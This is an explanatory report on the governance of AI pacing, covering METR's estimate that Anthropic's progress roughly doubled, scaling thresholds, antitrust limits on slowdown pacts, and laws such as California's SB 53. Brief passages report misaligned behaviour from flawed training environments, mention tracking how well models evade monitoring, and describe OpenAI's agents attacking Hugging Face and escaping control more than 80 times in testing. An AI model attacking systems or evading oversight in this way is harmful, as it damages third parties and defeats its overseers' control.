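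Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models more dangerous at a given level of ability.

Researchers would also keep improving their methods while the limit held. If those improvements added one point a month to a model's score, the next model after a six-month limit could gain six points at once. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call this an overhang and note that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

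They support Pachocki's limits anyway. An overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the delay, and they expect auditors to notice the worst cheating, after which developers could amend the standard. This seems right, but it depends on someone having the job of deciding whether a company has exceeded the limits, and Pachocki named nobody.

Kaplan would keep tracking loss, but would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these would have caught o3. But each is harder to measure than loss, and a company can understate a model's capability by testing it half-heartedly. Altman hopes the field will agree on common limits, and Kaplan says he is eager to work on shared measures. So far they have exchanged data, which is more than developers usually share,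 but no company has adopted a limit.

Anthropic has also published measures of how much of its research is led by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it uses its computing power. The first measure comes closest to what Amodei fears. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the commentator Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027. The projection is based on a short series of data and assumes that nothing interrupts the trend.

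### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The evaluators neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

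METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

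Including models from every developer brought the figure down to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. These explanations have opposite implications for which figure to trust, and the public data are not enough to tell which is right.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

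Doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If methods supply half of normal progress and computing power grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supply two-thirds, the figure is 2.5. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of that figure. Allowing for uncertainty about the original estimate, Cotra calculates that labour must rise to between four and nine times its normal level, and perhaps ten times once the easier discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff informally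 report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on her assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97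 from one of its leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra personally thinks Anthropic had already met it.

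The definition supports either answer. METR compared recent progress with the average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest stretch was 10% above the average, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.7. A threshold of exactly two is also of little use when the estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could wait for certainty, which would probably come too late for an early warning, or agree to act on the middle of the range.

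The public can't settle the matter because most of the key evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants the field to slow down. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred and describe which findings depended on them. But readers must trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

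### Acceleration during a call to slow down

AP (2026) reported METR's finding under a headline that contrasted it with the calls for a slowdown. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't show that the calls failed. METR examined roughly the year to October 2026, and Amodei's essay appeared less than seven weeks before the end of that period. Anthropic had probably begun work on most of the models METR examined before he wrote it. Amodei gave the acceleration as his first reason for asking for a slowdown, so METR's finding mostly confirms that he described his own company accurately.

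Later data bear more directly on what happened after September. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, states that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI also had a new internal model that month. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone can support the view that one model jumped ahead and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same, but that the internal models make this view hard to maintain.

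The two companies that said the most about pacing kept advancing quickly for at least two months afterwards. They might have advanced faster still without the calls, and the training delay suggests that Anthropic, at least, gave something up. Two or three months is also a short time to redirect companies of this size. An evaluator could better judge whether the calls slowed the companies by comparing each one's plans for training and computing power, dated before September, with what it then did, but nobody outside the companies has published such a comparison.

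Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast" under his plan, which makes its success harder to test. He may well be right, since half of a very high speed is still high. But then readers can't tell from new model releases whether pacing has worked, and a company could claim success at almost any speed. This is the best argument for a numerical limit, even one with the faults Kaplan describes.

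### The law on slowing down together

An agreement among competitors to hold back a product is close to what antitrust law is meant to prevent. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within about a week of the essay, both remarks appeared in a lawsuit. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of agreeing to slow AI, in a complaint based on the companies' public statements.

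Some critics think the companies exaggerate this obstacle. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, a lawyer, argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection. Both points apply best to sharing test methods or incident reports. They apply less well to an agreement on when companies may train their next models, because customers would get weaker products later and might pay more for existing ones.

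Kaplan describes a possible way around the antitrust risk, in which labs "individually" adopt common limits. A company that decides alone to train more slowly has not made an agreement with its competitors. But if several companies announce the same limit after publicly inviting one another to do so, plaintiffs will allege an agreement, and a court might let them try to prove it. A narrow exemption, under which a public authority approved each limit and competitors could not discuss prices or customers, would address most of the legal risk and some of the suspicion. The administration's "moat-digging" remark makes a broad exemption look unlikely for now.

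### Rivals, China and investors

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not. To address this, Amodei asks governments to require the same steps of every developer. He also relies on what he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic hires someone drawn by a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

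The mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits admire and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It is less convincing as a way to slow development, because ambitious researchers may prefer the company with the newest model. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. A government can act more directly. Parekh recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, longer than any release delay the leading companies have publicly agreed on among themselves.

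Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down at all. Amodei accepts that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement on safety. He welcomes the steps the White House has taken towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help in an emergency but would not limit training. Without a Chinese commitment that others could verify, American companies can slow down only for as long as their lead lasts. Slowing down may still be worthwhile, because they could use a six-month lead to work on safety, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy in the meantime.

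Investors may be harder to persuade than governments. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion ahead of its share sale. A companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), observes that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but not concerned enough to delay the sale. Anthropic could answer that a coordinated slowdown leaves each company's position relative to its rivals unchanged, and that its filing warned buyers about the acceleration. Still, new shareholders will have paid a price that assumes rapid growth, so promising them a slower company would have been easier before the sale than it will be afterwards.

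### Progress without more computing power

Many earlier plans for limiting AI focused on computing power because governments can count chips and see data centres. Recent progress makes this approach less effective. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. METR also found that computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

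Loss is a better measure here than a count of operations, because it reflects better methods as well as more computing power. However, it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that further training could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the limit.

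Computing power still matters because researchers need it to test their ideas. A company could cap the share of its computing power that goes to experiments on making models more capable, and move the rest to safety work or to serving customers. Larsen and colleagues warn that the company could reverse this just as easily. An outsider monitoring a data center's electricity use could not detect the change. Someone would have to check the purpose of the experiments, and even the researchers will sometimes disagree about whether an experiment counts as safety work.

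## How soft law becomes binding, and whether it delays binding law

Amodei wants legislators to put his ideas about pacing into a statute, and the companies that signed the White House accord wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn their promises into law. Both treat voluntary commitments as a step towards law. Critics suspect that well-publicised promises instead remove the pressure to legislate.

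### Rehearsal or substitute

Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, calls soft law a "living laboratory" for AI rules. A legislature that wants to require risk assessments can study how companies have done them voluntarily and copy what worked. Officials and engineers gain experience in the meantime. Companies that already pay for a practice may also stop opposing a rule that would impose the same cost on their rivals.

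Pasqua traces the transparency and accountability requirements in the EU's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. Similarly, California made safety frameworks compulsory two years after the first developers published them voluntarily. In both cases soft law supplied some of the content of a later statute, but that doesn't show that the statute came sooner or was stricter as a result. Australia adopted voluntary AI principles in 2019 and, as Pasqua notes, still had no AI statute more than five years later.

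The argument that soft law delays binding law is mostly economic. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett assume that people who want stricter rules must pay to organise and lobby for them. Firms can then do just enough voluntarily that a campaign is no longer worth its cost.

Suppose a statute would raise safety by 8 points, each worth 1 to the public, and a campaign certain to win it would cost 3. If firms do nothing, the public gains a net 5 by campaigning. If firms voluntarily provide 5 points, the statute would add only 3, which is what the campaign costs, so the public has no reason to campaign and the firms avoid providing the last 3 points. If lobbying gets harder and the campaign costs 6, firms need to provide only 2 points to prevent it.

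The public is no worse off in this example, because a statute worth 8 points minus a campaign costing 3 also leaves 5. Maxwell and colleagues likewise found conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides once they counted the cost of lobbying. But this depends on firms keeping their promises. If they promise 5 points and deliver 2, the public has passed up a statute worth 6 more points to save a campaign costing 3. People would campaign again if they knew, but outsiders miss many broken promises. Firms could also keep the promise until legislators lose interest and then withdraw it.

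In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether voluntary programmes reduce support for binding rules. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less eager for strict government rules, especially when every company in an industry took part. The experiments measured survey answers rather than votes on bills, but the result makes it harder to argue that a weak pledge does no harm.

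### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a company commits to 20 hacking tests in its framework but runs only 14, the state attorney general can now sue it. The company can still lawfully lower the number to 14 if it amends the framework and publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

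New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which follows a similar plan, in December 2025. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the California and New York laws with the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
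|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | Due January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| **Reporting serious incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
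| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | European Commission |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. When Anthropic's revenue was about $14 billion a year, it took in $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. The European maximum on the same revenue would be $420 million. A developer could face several American fines at once, though, and if a court found that it had broken its own safety rules, it might lose more money from customers leaving than from the fines.

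California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording, which it had written itself, was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

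SB 53 also did not cover the best-known incident of the year, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because the statute, as passed, required a loss of control to be reported only if it killed or injured someone. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, regards the narrowing as a mistake. Industry lobbying had also weakened SB 53, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state after the attack to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed.

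This history gives some support to both claims. California drew on voluntary frameworks for its legislation, but it required roughly what leading developers were already doing and left out most of what they had resisted.

### The European code

Developers write their own promises under SB 53, but independent experts chosen by the Commission drafted the EU's code of practice after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". A developer that signs it agrees to adopt a framework, evaluate its models, normally bring in independent evaluators, and send the Commission a report on each model before release. The developer can't lower these requirements by editing its own policy.

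OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta therefore has to convince the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting fines.

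Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. By early December it had announced no fines under these powers. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of whether the code works.

### Deception, negligence and purchasing

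A company's promise can become enforceable even where no AI statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission has long used its power over deceptive business practices against companies that break their own privacy policies. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order over privacy promises that the commission said it had not kept. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. The penalty came only after the second breach because the commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

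California is now trying this approach on AI safety promises. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On its first page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

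No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if California wins, deception law covers only claims specific enough to be false, so, like SB 53, it gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that makes no promises can't break one, but it could still face the nuisance claim.

Enforcers also choose which company statements to pursue. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which designing a chatbot to avoid discriminatory outputs could count as unfair or deceptive. The commission suggested that complying with Colorado's law against AI discrimination might expose a company to federal liability. It could therefore use its power over unfair or deceptive practices to hold a company to a safety promise, but also to punish it for keeping a promise about fairness.

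**Negligence** law doesn't require an injured person to show that the company promised her anything. An industry standard is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable because their tugs lacked radios that could have warned of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios. A care-robot maker could likewise follow every standard in its industry and still be found negligent if the whole industry had been careless.

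A company's own guidelines can also serve as evidence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI had loosened its published instructions on how ChatGPT should handle conversations about self-harm. In September 2026, senators considered writing a related duty into federal law. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials would then have to decide which steps were reasonable, and they would probably look to existing codes.

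**Public purchasing** turns a norm into a contract term. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to write two "unbiased AI principles", on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for its system's removal. But the buyer chooses the norm, and the Defense Department used its contracts to exclude Anthropic's restrictions.

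### Private verifiers with a public licence

Between a company's own promise and a full regulator lie several designs in which private bodies do the checking under government supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed one of them in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), when Clark was already at Anthropic, which he co-founded. It works in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious failures.
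2. It licenses private regulators that can show they have a way of achieving it.
3. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator and obey its rules, but may choose which one.
4. The government measures the results and revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to test models. This should help with the pacing problem, because the government wouldn't have to know how to test a model. But they could also compete by being lenient. Suppose a regulator's licence is worth $200 million in future profits, and leniency would bring in new business worth $10 million. Leniency is profitable unless it creates a more than 5% chance of losing the licence. The government can probably keep the chance above 5% by repeating a sample of the tests.

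The calculation assumes that the government is willing to revoke a licence. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained, and in 2005 American prosecutors settled a tax-shelter case against one of them, KPMG, without seeking a conviction, partly because they feared a conviction would leave only three. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so an AI regulator could soon face the same problem. Outcomes are also hard to measure when the failures that matter most are rare, because even a lenient regulator might go ten years without a disaster among its clients.

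In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled a market in which the government pays private regulators to oversee developers. They found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour works badly, because developers learn how hard each regulator looks and adjust to it. They propose paying regulators routinely and withholding the money from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

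Europe has long used licensed verifiers for medical devices. National authorities approve the verifiers, and manufacturers choose which one to hire. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU later required unannounced factory visits and supervised the verifiers more closely, but manufacturers still choose them.

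American legislators have proposed parts of this design. California's SB 813, which stalled in committee in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require third-party audits of the largest frontier developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An audit requirement creates demand for verifiers, but it guards against lenient audits only if somebody also licenses the verifiers and checks their work. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) refers to a model's anticipated benefits when defining acceptable risk mitigation, which would leave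 auditors considerable room for judgement.

A **statutory self-regulatory organisation** is the only verifier in its field, so it has no competitors. American brokers that deal with the public must generally join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them itself, whereas INPO depended on the nuclear regulator to punish firms. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

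The danger is that the industry captures the body meant to oversee it. In 1996 the commission censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to act against dealers who kept their trading margins artificially wide. The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the commission could review the decision. A similar organisation for AI would need a capable agency above it, so Congress would still have to create one. Senator Thom Tillis has suggested a looser arrangement, in which the industry proposes "self-imposed regs" with some form of certification, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

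### The accord and the blocked Senate bill

In the United States, soft law appeared to displace binding law on 29 September 2026. Six companies agreed at the White House to police themselves, and the same day the Senate declined to pass a bill that would have required outside review of their models.

*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce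 Committee, objected.

Some statements that day fit the displacement claim. Roll Call reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, when asked about legislation, committed to none and praised the industry's "statement of principles" with its internal and external reviews. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu.

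The timing fits that account less well. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on the 10th that senators hoped to introduce a bipartisan bill in mid-September. By the 16th, the window for legislating before the November elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). That week the Senate blocked a Republican's bill for an AI "kill switch" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and his Democratic negotiating partner, Amy Klobuchar, said their own talks had reached a standstill.

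Cruz also gave reasons unrelated to the accord. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the department too much authority and preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. He may not have given his real reasons, but he had held most of these views for some time.

We can't tell from a single objection how many senators would have voted for the bill. The objection also limits how much difference the accord could have made. If a mandatory bill had a one in twenty chance of passing before the election without the accord, the accord could have lowered that chance by at most five percentage points. The accord could matter more after the election, when Congress has time to act and members can point to an existing arrangement.

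Senators may have known about the accord before the signing, so the order of events can't rule out an effect. Better evidence would include:

- messages showing that the White House or the companies planned the accord to head off a bill;
- counts of supporters from before and after, with senators who changed sides citing the accord;
- successive drafts of the Cruz and Klobuchar bill in which a duty disappears because the companies have promised to do the same thing voluntarily;
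- a continued failure to legislate after the negotiators have settled their disputes over state laws and the board's powers.

A law that made the accord's four layers compulsory would support the claim that soft law serves as a rehearsal for binding law, particularly if legislators relied on what the first auditors had learned.

Developers had been making voluntary commitments since 2023, but California, New York and Illinois still passed binding laws. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI seven weeks after it signed the accord. Voluntary commitments therefore don't prevent all binding law. They may have weakened the state laws, though lobbying alone could explain that.

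Soft law could also do the most damage by displacing those state laws. The Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws too. Both drafts offered new federal duties in exchange. If Congress kept the override but dropped the duties because companies had signed an accord, a voluntary promise would replace laws already in force.
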